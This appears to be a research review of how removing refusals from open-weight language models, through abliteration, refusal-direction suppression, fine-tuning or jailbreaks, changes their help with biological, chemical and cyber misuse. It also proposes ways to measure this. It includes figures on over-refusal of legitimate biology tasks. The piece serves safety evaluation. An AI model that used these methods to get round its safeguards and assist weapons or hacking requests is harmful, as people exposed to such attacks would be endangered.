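Uncensored models help with more hazardous requests than their originals. The gain is largest where the original refuses a request it could have answered well. There is much less evidence that they give better help with any single request, and some small uncensored models agree to more requests but do hardly any better at the tasks. It is harder to say how much the extra help matters to a person, because human trials have mostly compared people using an AI model with people using only the internet, and none seems to have compared a model with its uncensored version.

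### Knowledge multiplied by willingness

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit FAR.AI, covers the widest range of model sizes. It includes tests of ten open-weight models, from a Qwen model with half a billion weights to a Llama model with 405 billion. The study defines a model's "effective dangerous capability" as its ability to respond to harmful requests with accurate, usable instructions. The safety gap is the difference in this ability between a released model and the same model with its refusals removed.

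The researchers estimated how effectively a model helps with hazardous tasks by multiplying two measurements, its knowledge and its willingness to comply. They measured knowledge with WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but cover subjects relevant to weapons and hacking. They measured willingness with 1,111 harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and a judge model recorded whether each answer complied. Asking dangerous questions and having experts mark the answers would be more direct, but the researchers knew of no suitable set of questions and answers, and publishing one would be risky.

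The knowledge test scores an answer to every question, even if the model would have refused to give one. The researchers counted whichever of the four answer letters the model gave the highest probability as its answer. Removing refusals therefore can't raise the score just by making the model answer more questions.

Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful questions, though Llama 3.3 70B complied far more often than the other original Llama models. After the researchers removed refusals, by abliteration or by further training, compliance reached as much as 95%. Removing refusals hardly changed what the models knew. In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size from about 55% to about 85%, and was similar before and after removal. The largest model was too big for the researchers to abliterate, so they removed its refusals only by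 further training.

These results explain why the gap grows with model size even if removing refusals doesn't make a model more capable. A small model and a large one may both go from refusing almost everything to refusing almost nothing, but the large one's answers are more accurate. In the example below, the accuracy figures come from the study, and the compliance rates are invented round numbers.

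| | Smallest Llama | Largest Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on biology questions | 55% | 85% |
| Compliance before removal | 4% | 4% |
| Compliance after removal | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy × compliance, before | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| Accuracy × compliance, after | 49.5% | 76.5% |
| Safety gap | 47.3 points | 73.1 points |

Both models gain 86 points of compliance, but the gap is about 1.5 times as large for the larger model. This may understate the difference between the models, because random guessing would score about 25%. The smaller model scores 30 points above that and the larger one 60.

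Hazardous tasks also tend to have many steps. If a task had ten steps, and each model got a step right as often as it answers these questions correctly, the small model would succeed in about one attempt in 400 and the large one in about one in five. Real steps are very different from multiple-choice questions, and a user can catch some mistakes, but small differences in accuracy per step can still lead to large differences in how often the whole task succeeds.

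The multiplication could also overstate the danger. It assumes that a model is equally accurate on dangerous and harmless questions, which Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. No expert checked whether the answers to the harmful questions would work. The TruthfulQA results for newer models also suggest that an edited model can keep its multiple-choice scores while writing less truthful answers.

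Further training caused this kind of damage. The retrained models' answers to harmless trivia questions were typically 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals', though the loss was smaller in larger models. Abliterated models answered about as well as before. The WMDP scores did not show this difference, so a knowledge test alone is a poor guide to how useful an altered model is.

Both model families date from 2024, and newer models of the same size know more. If removal still leaves knowledge intact, the gap should widen with each new generation as well as with size. Later studies also cover tasks that a multiple-choice test leaves out, such as repairing code, using a web browser, and working with a person for several weeks.

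### Agreeing to more without doing better

Security work is a good test because much of it is legitimate and models still refuse some of it. In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three small Qwen models 30 authorized defensive tasks, such as classifying software flaws and repairing vulnerable code, along with 20 general tasks and 10 requests for misuse. They then suppressed a refusal direction while the models were running, without editing the weights.

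| Version (average of three models) | Security tasks refused | Security score (0 to 1) | Misuse requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 17% | 0.46 | 10% |
| Original, told the work is authorized | 11% | 0.47 | 7% |
| Random direction suppressed | 11% | 0.47 | 10% |
| Refusal direction suppressed | 11% | 0.50 | 47% |
| Trained on security tasks | 0% | 0.87 | 13% |

Suppressing the refusal direction raised the share of misuse requests the models answered by 37 percentage points, but raised their security score by only 0.04. Even that gain may have come from attempting more tasks, with no increase in ability. The original models attempted 83% of the security tasks and scored 0.46 overall, or about 0.55 per attempted task if refused tasks scored zero. The edited models attempted 89%, which at the same score per attempt would give about 0.49 overall, close to the roughly 0.50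 they scored.

The models refused just as few security tasks when the researchers suppressed a random direction or told the original models that the work was authorized. Neither change made them answer more misuse requests. A sentence of context would have helped someone with a legitimate task almost as much as an uncensored model would, just as it helped the Swiss court.

Lack of skill limited these models far more than refusals did. Training them on security examples raised the score to 0.87, a much larger change than removing refusals produced. The researchers generated the training examples themselves, and these may resemble the test tasks, so some of the gain could come from learning the expected kind of answer. In a separate check, they ran the repaired code for four tasks. The original model and the version without its refusal direction each passed one, and the version trained on security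 examples passed two.

The sample is small. Each version of the three models received 10 misuse requests, so the rise from 10% to 47% means about 14 answers out of 30 instead of three. The study used fixed rules, with no human check, to classify answers as containing procedural language, and nobody tested whether the procedures would work. In an earlier pilot with fewer tasks, the security scores of all three Qwen models fell by 0.08 to 0.12 after the same edit. It is therefore uncertain whether the edit slightly helps or slightly harms performance, but the edited models answered more misuse requests in both experiments.

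A broader edit that suppressed several directions at once scored 0.51 and left misuse unchanged at 10%. As with the selective edits described earlier, the spread to other kinds of request seems to depend on the method used to remove refusals.

None of the three models has more than 3 billion weights. The results fit the pattern that Dombrowski and colleagues found, since an edit can only expose abilities a model already has, and small models have fewer of them. A large model that refused the same tasks might gain much more from the edit.

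### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered two things an attacker might do: train the model to stop refusing, and train it further to make it better at biology or hacking.

The training against refusals brought the model's refusal rate close to zero and could do so without lowering its score on a difficult science test. This in effect made it a helpful-only model. The researchers then trained it further for biology, using specialist data and a web browser. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, which very few hobbyists have.

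One of the biology tests asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model refused and scored zero, while the fully trained version did better than human experts, who scored about 20%. Because the zero came from refusals, the difference between the two models' scores doesn't show how much the training added to the model's knowledge.

The other biology tests mostly use harmless questions, which the released model seldom refused, so removing refusals could improve its scores only slightly. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the overall improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the web browser. Even after training aimed at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the model remained worse at this than human experts.

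The released gpt-oss model never refused the cybersecurity test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Specialist training improved results so little that the gain could be due to chance, and no version of gpt-oss did better than OpenAI's closed model o3. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach. Without hints, none of the models completed any of the exercises in simulated computer networks.

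AI models have become much better at long computer tasks since then, so these scores are a poor guide to what an open-weight model can do now. But the explanation for the missing gain should still hold, because removing refusals can't improve results on tasks the model already attempts.

A developer could also leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that removing refusals would expose less. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss. The researchers removed refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a similar model trained without this reduction, and found no sign that gpt-oss was worse at biology. This is evidence that this fairly mild filtering was ineffective, but removing much more of the text might have a larger effect.

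### A benchmark for terrorist misuse

For *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), the London-based non-profit Tech Against Terrorism gave 27 models almost 2,500 requests based on ways terrorists use AI. Other people had already abliterated two of the models. The testers scored disposition and uplift separately. Disposition means whether a model refused, complied, or opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. To score uplift, the testers searched the web for the same request, collected what a competent person could find in a comparable time, and graded how far the model's answer went beyond that.

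Across all the models, 57% of responses were full refusals and 15% were hedged compliance. About a third gave usable uplift. The two abliterated models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

The release doesn't include separate uplift scores for those two models or compliance rates for their originals. Its results therefore show that the abliterated models were very willing to help, but not how much the edits changed their compliance or how good the extra help was. Two Mistral models also ranked at the bottom, so users may be able to find a permissive model that hasn't been altered.

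The uplift score compares one text with another, so it doesn't measure what people achieve with the answers. Nobody tested how much further novices got with them than people with a search engine. The score could be too high if an answer contains mistakes that only become apparent in practice. It could also be too low, because each request got one answer and a real user can ask follow-up questions. Tech Against Terrorism itself warns that "a refusal rate is not a safety rating", and the uplift score is still more useful than a compliance rate for estimating how much information a model adds.

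The organization's incident tracker also lists over 30 publicly reported cases of terrorism, extremism or mass violence where someone used AI for practical help. It links these cases to more than 70 deaths. The cases don't show what the attackers would have managed without AI, and the total doesn't separate uncensored models from ordinary ones.

### What people achieve with a model

Measuring uplift properly means giving some people a model and others an alternative, then comparing the results. AI companies had published few such trials by July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for six other developers. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. All could use the internet, and some could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic's *Why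 do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, got much higher scores and made far fewer critical mistakes.

Anthropic used a helpful-only model in a more demanding trial, described in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctoral-level training, but no weapons expertise, had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 possible critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used the helpful-only model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. The six people with only the internet did significantly worse than the helpful-only group. Nobody in any group wrote a complete protocol.

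In a related trial, ten biologists used the helpful-only model to plan a catastrophic scenario. Graders found no plan that the model had helped greatly with and that was also likely to work. They also noticed that the model sometimes developed a user's unworkable idea without questioning it. Abliterated models seem to have a similar weakness, since many of them are worse at correcting false assumptions. But nobody in the trial used the ordinary version of Mythos, so it is unclear whether the lack of refusal training contributed to the helpful-only model's weakness.

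The other trials have the same gap. They measure how much a cooperative model helps compared with the internet or an older model, but not how much of that help people would have lost if the model had kept its refusals.

A study of ordinary models gives an indirect answer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult questions and computer tasks relevant to biosecurity. People who could use several leading models got about 17% right after statistical adjustment, compared with about 5% for people with only the internet. (The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, and the accuracy itself rose a little over threefold.)

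The models in this study still had their safeguards, but 89.6% of users gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. If ordinary refusals barely hindered these users, removing the refusals would have added little. This may not apply to openly malicious requests, because most of the tasks were scientific questions that a student or researcher could also ask. Users who gave no indication of difficulty may also have met some refusals.

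The models often scored higher on their own than novices did when using them. For example, on one molecular biology test, models alone scored 0.49 and people using them scored 0.25. A more capable or more willing model is of limited use to someone who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

In one virology task, access to the models gave no advantage. People with only the internet scored 0.58, while those with models scored 0.53. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, which may have already given them the information they would have needed from a model.

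The effects were smaller in laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus. The developers' separate safety classifiers were off, but the paper doesn't describe the models as helpful-only, so they may still have refused some requests.

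| Result | With AI models and internet | With internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in the group | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

So few people completed the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through most of the steps, even when they didn't finish.

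Users struggled to get correct, specific advice for the harder tasks, and the models often gave them wrong sequences or materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More practice with AI, or a better model, might have changed the result, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

Two smaller laboratory trials provide little further evidence. Anthropic found no uplift from Claude in a 2024 pilot with eight people, but the tasks were fairly basic and all participants did well, with or without Claude. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) compared people using ChatGPT o1 and the internet with people using only the internet, but had too few participants for a statistically significant result.

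These trials suggest that removing a model's refusals matters most when its answer is almost the finished product, such as a phishing message or a short program. Laboratory work also requires materials, manual skill and the ability to notice mistakes. This conclusion is an inference, because the trials cover only biology and none tested the effect of removing refusals.

An incorrect answer from an uncensored model might help a malicious user less than a refusal would. Zhang and colleagues argue that a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere, while one who gets a plausible wrong answer may waste effort on an approach that won't work. A less truthful uncensored model could therefore have negative uplift on some tasks. This would be a poor safeguard, because it works only while the model is wrong and the user doesn't notice.

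### Help compared with what?

People who disagree about whether uncensored models are dangerous may be comparing them with different things. Suppose a student could solve 8 of 20 chemistry problems with a web search, 11 with the original tutor, 15 with their own edited version of it, and 16 with an edited version downloaded from Hugging Face. The downloaded model's uplift is 8 problems over a web search, 5 over the original tutor, and 1 over the student's own version.

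*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of biology assistants, deals with this by measuring uplift from a stated reference condition. It also specifies that this uplift is a change in benchmark results, not in what people can do. Other studies would be easier to compare if they were as explicit.

#### A web search

Anthropic argues that AI help should be compared with the most easily accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet. This baseline shows AI's whole contribution, which is what matters when asking whether more people can now do something dangerous. The controlled trials and Tech Against Terrorism also use it.

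A fixed baseline also makes gradual increases in danger easier to notice. If each new model is only slightly more helpful than the last, comparing it with its predecessor will always show a small increase, even when ten such increases add up to a large one. In its Mythos system card, Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker.

This baseline is weak because the measured uplift includes everything the original model could already do. If an ordinary chatbot would have explained most of a procedure, the uplift over a web search is a poor measure of the effect of removing refusals. Many people now have such a chatbot, so they would not realistically rely on a search engine alone.

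#### The unedited model

Comparing an uncensored model with its original is the best way to find out what the alteration did. Both start with the same knowledge, so a difference in the help they give can be traced to the alteration. The safety gap is one such comparison. This kind of comparison is also the fairest to makers of uncensored models, who shouldn't be blamed for knowledge the developer put in the original.

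The gain over this baseline can differ greatly between tasks. It is large when the original model refuses nearly everything, as gpt-oss did on the test about biological threats, and zero when the original model refuses nothing, as in the cybersecurity tests.

The benefit of an uncensored model also depends on how hard the user of the original tries. Tech Against Terrorism found that presenting the same request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Someone who rewords requests or uses a jailbreak will get more help from the original, so comparing the two models on one plain request overstates what that person gains from the uncensored version. However, some jailbreaks make the answers worse, an effect known as the jailbreak tax.

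#### What a user could make from the public weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough skill and equipment can try to remove its refusals. One could argue, then, that the developer's decision to publish was the one that mattered, and that someone who uploads an uncensored version adds only convenience. Free tools such as Heretic strengthen this argument by making refusals easier to remove, and AI coding assistants strengthen it too. Altering an open-weight biology model used to take time, skill and experience in computational biology, but GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that these assistants are lowering those requirements.

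The reply, in line with Alan Woodward's worry, is that a ready-made model matters to people who would never alter one themselves. Young's comparison suggests that a public release is also likely to refuse less than a first attempt at home. Editing a large model also requires sufficiently powerful computers. The homemade version is therefore a fair baseline only for skilled users with the right equipment.

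When developers decide whether to publish a model's weights, they use a related baseline, the help already available from other open-weight models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most biology evaluations. If that is right, withholding gpt-oss would have denied attackers very little and kept a useful model from everyone else.

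Wallace and colleagues note that they gave gpt-oss specialist training but tested rival open-weight models without it, so the rivals' worst-case abilities are probably higher than their scores. The comparison therefore probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to its rivals, which strengthens the case that its release added little danger.

They also accept the main objection to judging releases this way. Each developer can truthfully report that its model adds little to what is already public, even if the releases together bring open-weight models to a dangerous level. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well as the difference from existing models.

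If a hosting site removes one abliterated copy, people can still download other copies or make their own, so the uplift from that copy may be small. A developer deciding whether to publish a much more capable model can't use the same argument, because the public has no weights to edit until the model is released. The developer therefore has to count the help that the model could give once its refusals are removed.

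## How can an evaluation separate willingness from capability?

An evaluation can separate willingness from capability by measuring both how often a model complies and how good its answers are when it does. When the original model refuses, evaluators can't see how well it would have answered, so they have to estimate its ability some other way. Several methods exist, but none is good enough to use alone.

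### Splitting a change in help

Let C be the share of hazardous requests that a model complies with. Let Q be the average quality of its answers when it complies, from 0 (useless) to 1 (correct and fully usable). The model's effective help, E, is the product of the two:

E = C × Q

A refusal therefore counts as no help. Dombrowski and colleagues used a similar product, but took their quality figure from a separate multiple-choice test.

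Now suppose someone edits the model. If C₀ and Q₀ describe the original and C₁ and Q₁ the edited version, the change in effective help is C₁Q₁ − C₀Q₀. It splits exactly into a willingness part and a capability part:

change in E = (C₁ − C₀) × (Q₀ + Q₁)/2 + (Q₁ − Q₀) × (C₀ + C₁)/2

The willingness part is the change in compliance times the average quality, and the capability part is the change in quality times the average compliance. The two parts add up exactly to the total change, because the mixed terms C₁Q₀ and C₀Q₁ cancel when the products are expanded.

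Here is an invented case.

| | Original | Edited | Change | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance (C) | 0.10 | 0.90 | +0.80 | 0.50 |
| Quality when complying (Q) | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| Effective help (E) | 0.050 | 0.432 | +0.382 | |

Willingness contributes 0.80 × 0.49 = +0.392, and capability contributes −0.02 × 0.50 = −0.010. The edited model gives more than eight times as much help as the original, even though it is slightly worse at the tasks.

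Using averages is a convention. An evaluator could instead multiply the increase in compliance by the original model's quality, which gives +0.400 for willingness and −0.018 for capability, or by the edited model's quality, which gives +0.384 and −0.002. All three methods give a total of +0.382. Averaging avoids an arbitrary choice about which change came first, and that choice matters more when compliance and quality both change a lot.

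Some published scores already combine C and Q, including StrongREJECT, which Dombrowski and colleagues used to measure compliance. According to the formula in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), a refusal scores zero, and any other answer gets the average of two ratings, for how specific and how convincing it is. The average score over many requests is therefore C × Q. A score of 0.40 could mean that a model answers half of the requests at a quality of 0.80, or 80% of them at 0.50. Because one of the ratings is for how convincing an answer is, a confident wrong answer can also score well.

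Studies of models' persuasiveness have the same problem. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) finds that these studies have no common way of handling refusals. According to the paper, counting a refusal as zero describes the model as deployed, while leaving refusals out describes the model when it is willing. These two measures are E and Q, and a study of uncensored models should report both.

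### What a refusal hides

An evaluator can judge the quality of the original model's answers only on the requests it accepts, and those may not be typical. Suppose someone asks the chemistry tutor 100 questions about dangerous substances. The original tutor accepts only ten easy ones, about storing household cleaners. The edited tutor answers those ten and 80 harder ones.

| Questions | Number | Original's quality | Edited tutor's quality |
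| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy, both tutors answer | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Hard, only the edited tutor answers | 80 | Unknown | 0.45 |
| Neither tutor answers | 10 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Average over the answers given | | 0.80 | 0.49 |

The edited tutor did just as well as the original on every question that both answered. Average quality falls from 0.80 to 0.49 because the edited tutor attempted harder questions, but the formula would give a capability loss of about 0.16.

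The bias can also be in the opposite direction. A model may refuse easy textbook questions because they contain alarming words, yet answer obscure technical ones. Removing its refusals would then raise the average quality of its answers without making it any better at chemistry.

Comparing the two models only on requests that both accept removes this bias, but it discards most of the data. It also doesn't measure the original model's ability on the requests it refused, which are usually the ones that matter. To estimate that ability from the accepted requests, an evaluator has to assume that the refused ones are equally difficult.

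### A model that refused everything

*Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose refusals completely hid its ability. The researchers wanted flawed code to train programs that detect security flaws. They gave 70 safe pieces of Python code (20 web applications and 50 short snippets) to three sizes of the Qwen2.5-Coder model and asked for versions with a common database vulnerability. They tested each model three times on each piece, both before and after abliteration.

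The table shows how often the models refused and how often they produced the requested flaw, both as shares of all requests.

| Model and type of code | Refused, before → after | Succeeded, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 billion weights, web applications | 100% → 0% | 0% → 88.3% |
| 14 billion weights, snippets | 100% → 0% | 0% → 96.7% |
| 7 billion weights, web applications | 73.3% → 0% | 21.7% → 90.0% |
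| 7 billion weights, snippets | 4.7% → 0% | 94.0% → 89.3% |
| 3 billion weights, web applications | 0% → 1.7% | 31.7% → 25.0% |
| 3 billion weights, snippets | 6.7% → 0% | 50.0% → 48.0% |

The largest original model produced no valid code because it refused every request. It much more likely already had the ability to write Python than gained it through abliteration, since the edit included no training in programming. Its score alone could therefore be mistaken for evidence that it lacked the skill.

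However, the formula can't confirm this, because the original model made no attempts and its quality is therefore zero divided by zero. If its hidden quality on the snippets was 0, half of the 0.967 gain in effective help came from capability. If its hidden quality was 1, willingness contributed slightly more than the whole gain. This model's scores on the task are compatible with both cases.

The middle-sized model's results make it possible to separate willingness from quality, meaning the share of attempts that succeed. Converted to counts, they show that the original complied with 16 of 60 requests about web applications and succeeded in 13 of those 16, or 81%. The abliterated version complied with all 60 and succeeded in 54, or 90%. The success rate across all 60 requests rose by 0.683, of which willingness accounts for 0.628 and quality for 0.055. The gain in quality may be due to chance,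 since two more successes would have raised the original's quality to 94%, above the abliterated version's.

On the snippets, the same model stopped refusing the few requests it had refused before, but it still succeeded less often. Greater willingness raised its success rate by 0.044, while lower quality reduced it by 0.091. The edited model's results varied by several points between runs, so the loss of quality may also be due to chance.

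Refusals can distort the comparison when the two types of code are combined. The original middle-sized model attempted nearly all the snippets but few of the web applications, which were harder for it. Across both types, it succeeded on 97% of the tasks it complied with, and the edited model succeeded on 90%. About three points of this seven-point gap appear only because the edited model attempted many more web applications.

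The smallest model rarely refused, so removing its refusals achieved nothing. It often copied the safe code and added a comment, or changed the wrong part. Carleo and colleagues conclude that abliteration only unlocks ability a model already has. Their data fit this well but cover only one kind of flaw, one programming language and one model family.

Human reviewers checked only code that at least one automatic scanner had flagged, so the true success rates may be somewhat higher. The researchers also accepted an edited model only if it passed a check for fluent text and plausible Python, so the high share of valid code after abliteration (at least 93%) is weaker evidence about edits that have not been checked.

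### Harmless tasks that need the same skills

To estimate the ability that refusals hide, evaluators can test the original model on harmless tasks that need the same skills as the hazardous ones. If a model never refuses to repair ordinary code, its score on that task measures how well it repairs code.

*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) included such tasks, and they changed its conclusion. The study compared four original models with uncensored versions on 30 security tasks, and each model attempted each task five times. The models could read files and run commands in a closed test environment. The uncensored version of Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 14.0% of its runs, and the original succeeded in 0.7%.

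The uncensored Gemma models seem to be generally better at this kind of work than the original, which would explain the gap without refusals. The records of the original's runs contain no refusals, and the uncensored models also did much better on 20 ordinary coding tasks. The original tended to read the right file and then name the wrong function. The cause of the difference in skill is unclear, because someone else made the uncensored versions and may have changed more than their refusals.

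The other families don't show the same gain. Success fell from 5.3% to 2.0% for a Qwen model and from 3.3% to zero for a Llama model. The abliterated Llama model usually failed to use the tools in the required format, so an evaluation would be wrong to count every failure as a lack of security knowledge.

David and Gervais set four conditions for concluding that safety training holds a model back on security work in particular. The uncensored version must succeed more often than the original on the same tasks. The original must refuse more, or leave out more of the necessary security work. The original's failures must occur at steps specific to security. Finally, the two versions must not show a similar gap on ordinary coding. The Gemma models did not meet this last condition.

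However, models sometimes refuse harmless tasks. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. The tests included 61 legitimate biology tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused a larger share of the legitimate tasks than of the hazardous ones, probably because the legitimate tasks contained more alarming words.

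Most of these refusals came from filters that companies run separately from the model. GPT-5.5, for example, refused 4% of the legitimate tasks itself, while OpenAI's filter blocked another 40%. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has no such filter, so the problem should be smaller for the models considered here. Evaluators should still count refusals on their harmless tasks instead of assuming there are none.

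It is also hard to know whether a harmless task needs the same skills as a hazardous one. A harmless chemistry problem and a hazardous one may involve the same calculation, but the hazardous one may also depend on a fact that the developer removed from the training data. An edited model could then do well on the harmless problem and badly on the hazardous one.

### Knowledge tests and helpful-only models

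A multiple-choice test can measure knowledge even in a model that would refuse to answer. Dombrowski and colleagues used a scoring method that gets an answer to every question from both the original and the altered model, so refusals can't affect which questions are compared.

The weakness is that a model can keep its knowledge score and still write worse answers, as the retrained models in that study did. Other behavior can change too. Fafuła found that the original and abliterated Qwen models followed the required answer format equally well but made different predictions about share prices. Following a format is a narrow skill, but the result suggests that one unchanged score shouldn't be treated as proof that an edit changed only refusals.

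A helpful-only model gives the most direct estimate of capability because it can attempt the requests that the original model refuses. Evaluators can use its answers as a proxy for those the original would have given if it had not refused.

The developer trained the helpful-only model differently from the original, so it may not be an exact substitute. An evaluator can check how close it is by giving both models harmless tasks. If their scores match, the helpful-only model's score on hazardous tasks is a reasonable estimate of the original's hidden ability. If they differ, the gap roughly indicates how far off that estimate could be.

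Developers seldom share helpful-only models with outsiders. Outside researchers can't use an uncensored model from Hugging Face as the baseline for testing whether removing refusals changes ability, because someone has already removed that model's refusals, which may have changed its ability.

### Teaching a model to refuse arithmetic

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) used harmless questions with known answers, so they could measure the original models' ability on every question. The questions included 1,000 school mathematics problems and 1,000 biology questions. They made the models refuse these subjects, either by instructing them to or by training them on examples of refusals. They then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway, and compared these with the original models' answers.

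They call the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when the jailbroken model answers) / original accuracy

The original Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9% of the school problems. The jailbreak that reduced accuracy most, in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request, had a tax of 91%, leaving an accuracy of about 8%. How often a jailbreak got an answer was a poor predictor of its tax.

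Retraining the model to answer questions on the subject again had little effect on its accuracy. This result is the most relevant to uncensored models, because their makers also change the weights. It suggests that removing refusals need not damage a model much. But Nikolić and colleagues tested no abliterated models, so their figures can't be applied directly to abliteration.

A researcher could easily extend the method by training a copy of an open-weight model to refuse chemistry questions, abliterating that copy, and testing it on ordinary chemistry questions. The untouched model would provide the correct baseline for every question, since refusals would not hide any of its ability.

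A model trained for a few hours to refuse arithmetic may not refuse in the same way as one with a developer's full safety training. Nikolić and colleagues partly answered this objection by rewording mathematics problems to involve crimes. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of these because of its own safety training. They also reworded the problems to involve things like unicorns, to check whether strange wording alone caused mistakes. When jailbreaks got the model to answer the crime problems, its accuracy was up to 26% lower than on the unicorn problems.

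Reworded problems, such as adding up a smuggler's earnings, could test the removal of genuine refusals from an open-weight model. But solving them requires no knowledge of smuggling, so they would test general reasoning rather than hazardous knowledge.

The tax also has a selection problem. It compares the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answered with the original model's accuracy on all the questions. In one test, a jailbreak got answers to fewer than a fifth of the biology questions, and those may have been unusually easy or hard. Comparing both models on only the questions that the jailbroken model answered would solve this, and it is possible here because the original answered them all.

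### A proposed comparison of five versions

None of these methods alone shows whether adult-fiction training makes a model more helpful with hazardous tasks. The test proposed below starts with one open-weight model that refuses most hazardous requests but does well on harmless tasks in the same subjects.

| Version | What the researchers do | What it is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Nothing | Starting point |
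| Neutral training | Train it on ordinary fiction | Measures the effect of further training in general |
| Adult-fiction training | Train it on explicit fiction of the same length and format | Measures what the explicit material adds |
| Refusal removal | Abliterate the original | Measures the effect of removing refusals alone |
| Adult fiction and refusal removal | Do both | Resembles many community releases |

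The neutral version is essential because, without it, researchers could blame explicit fiction for a change that any further training would have caused. *Ablating Safety* included a similar control, training three small Qwen models on 480 harmless general examples. Their compliance with misuse requests rose from 10% to 30%. This is only about six more answers out of 30, but it fits the other evidence that harmless training weakens refusals.

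The same control raised the models' score on general tasks from 0.74 to 0.88. Even neutral training can change ability, which is another reason to compare the adult-fiction version with the control as well as the original.

Researchers would give every version hazardous requests to measure compliance, and harmless tasks in the same subjects to measure skill. They should also include multiple-choice questions on those subjects and some requests for explicit fiction. The fiction requests would show whether the training had its intended effect. If it hadn't, finding no change in compliance with hazardous requests would mean little.

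The invented results below show what the evaluation might find. The quality scores come from the harmless tasks, which all five versions attempt, and serve as an estimate of quality on the hazardous ones.

| Version | Compliance (C) | Quality (Q) | Effective help (E) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| Neutral training | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| Adult-fiction training | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.115 |
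| Refusal removal | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.432 |
| Adult fiction and refusal removal | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.418 |

In this example, adult-fiction training raises compliance by 15 percentage points, but neutral training accounts for 10 of them. The version with both adult-fiction training and refusal removal would rank first by compliance, yet it gives slightly less effective help than the version with refusal removal alone. Its extra compliance adds 0.023 to effective help, but its lower quality subtracts 0.037.

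Other results would support other conclusions.

| Result | What it would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| Neutral and adult-fiction training raise compliance equally | Training in general weakens refusals, and explicit material adds nothing |
| Adult-fiction training raises compliance much more | Something about the explicit material weakens refusals of hazardous requests |
| Refusal removal raises compliance and leaves skill unchanged | Removal exposes ability the model already had |
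| Refusal removal raises compliance and lowers skill | Removal also damages ability, although total help may still rise |
| Refusal removal raises skill on tasks the original never refused | Removal improves ability, so it does more than expose it |
| Compliance rises but skill is close to zero in every version | The model has little ability to expose |
| Adding adult fiction to refusal removal changes nothing | Fiction training matters little once the refusals are gone |

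*Ablating Safety* contains similar rules. For example, if refusals fall and success doesn't change, researchers may claim only that refusals fell. Adding the paper's random-direction control to the proposed comparison would take little extra work. If a random edit has the same effect as suppressing the refusal direction, the effect isn't specific to refusal.

A sixth version, with neutral training and refusal removal, would also be useful. If the version with adult fiction and refusal removal were unusually helpful, the original five versions couldn't show whether the explicit material or the extra training was responsible.

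### Guarding against false results

Small tests can't detect the differences that matter here. *Ablating Safety* used ten misuse requests per model, which is enough to notice compliance rising from 10% to 90%. Reliably telling 20% from 25%, the invented compliance rates for neutral and adult-fiction training, would take about 1,100 requests per version by a standard calculation, or somewhat fewer if every version received the same requests.

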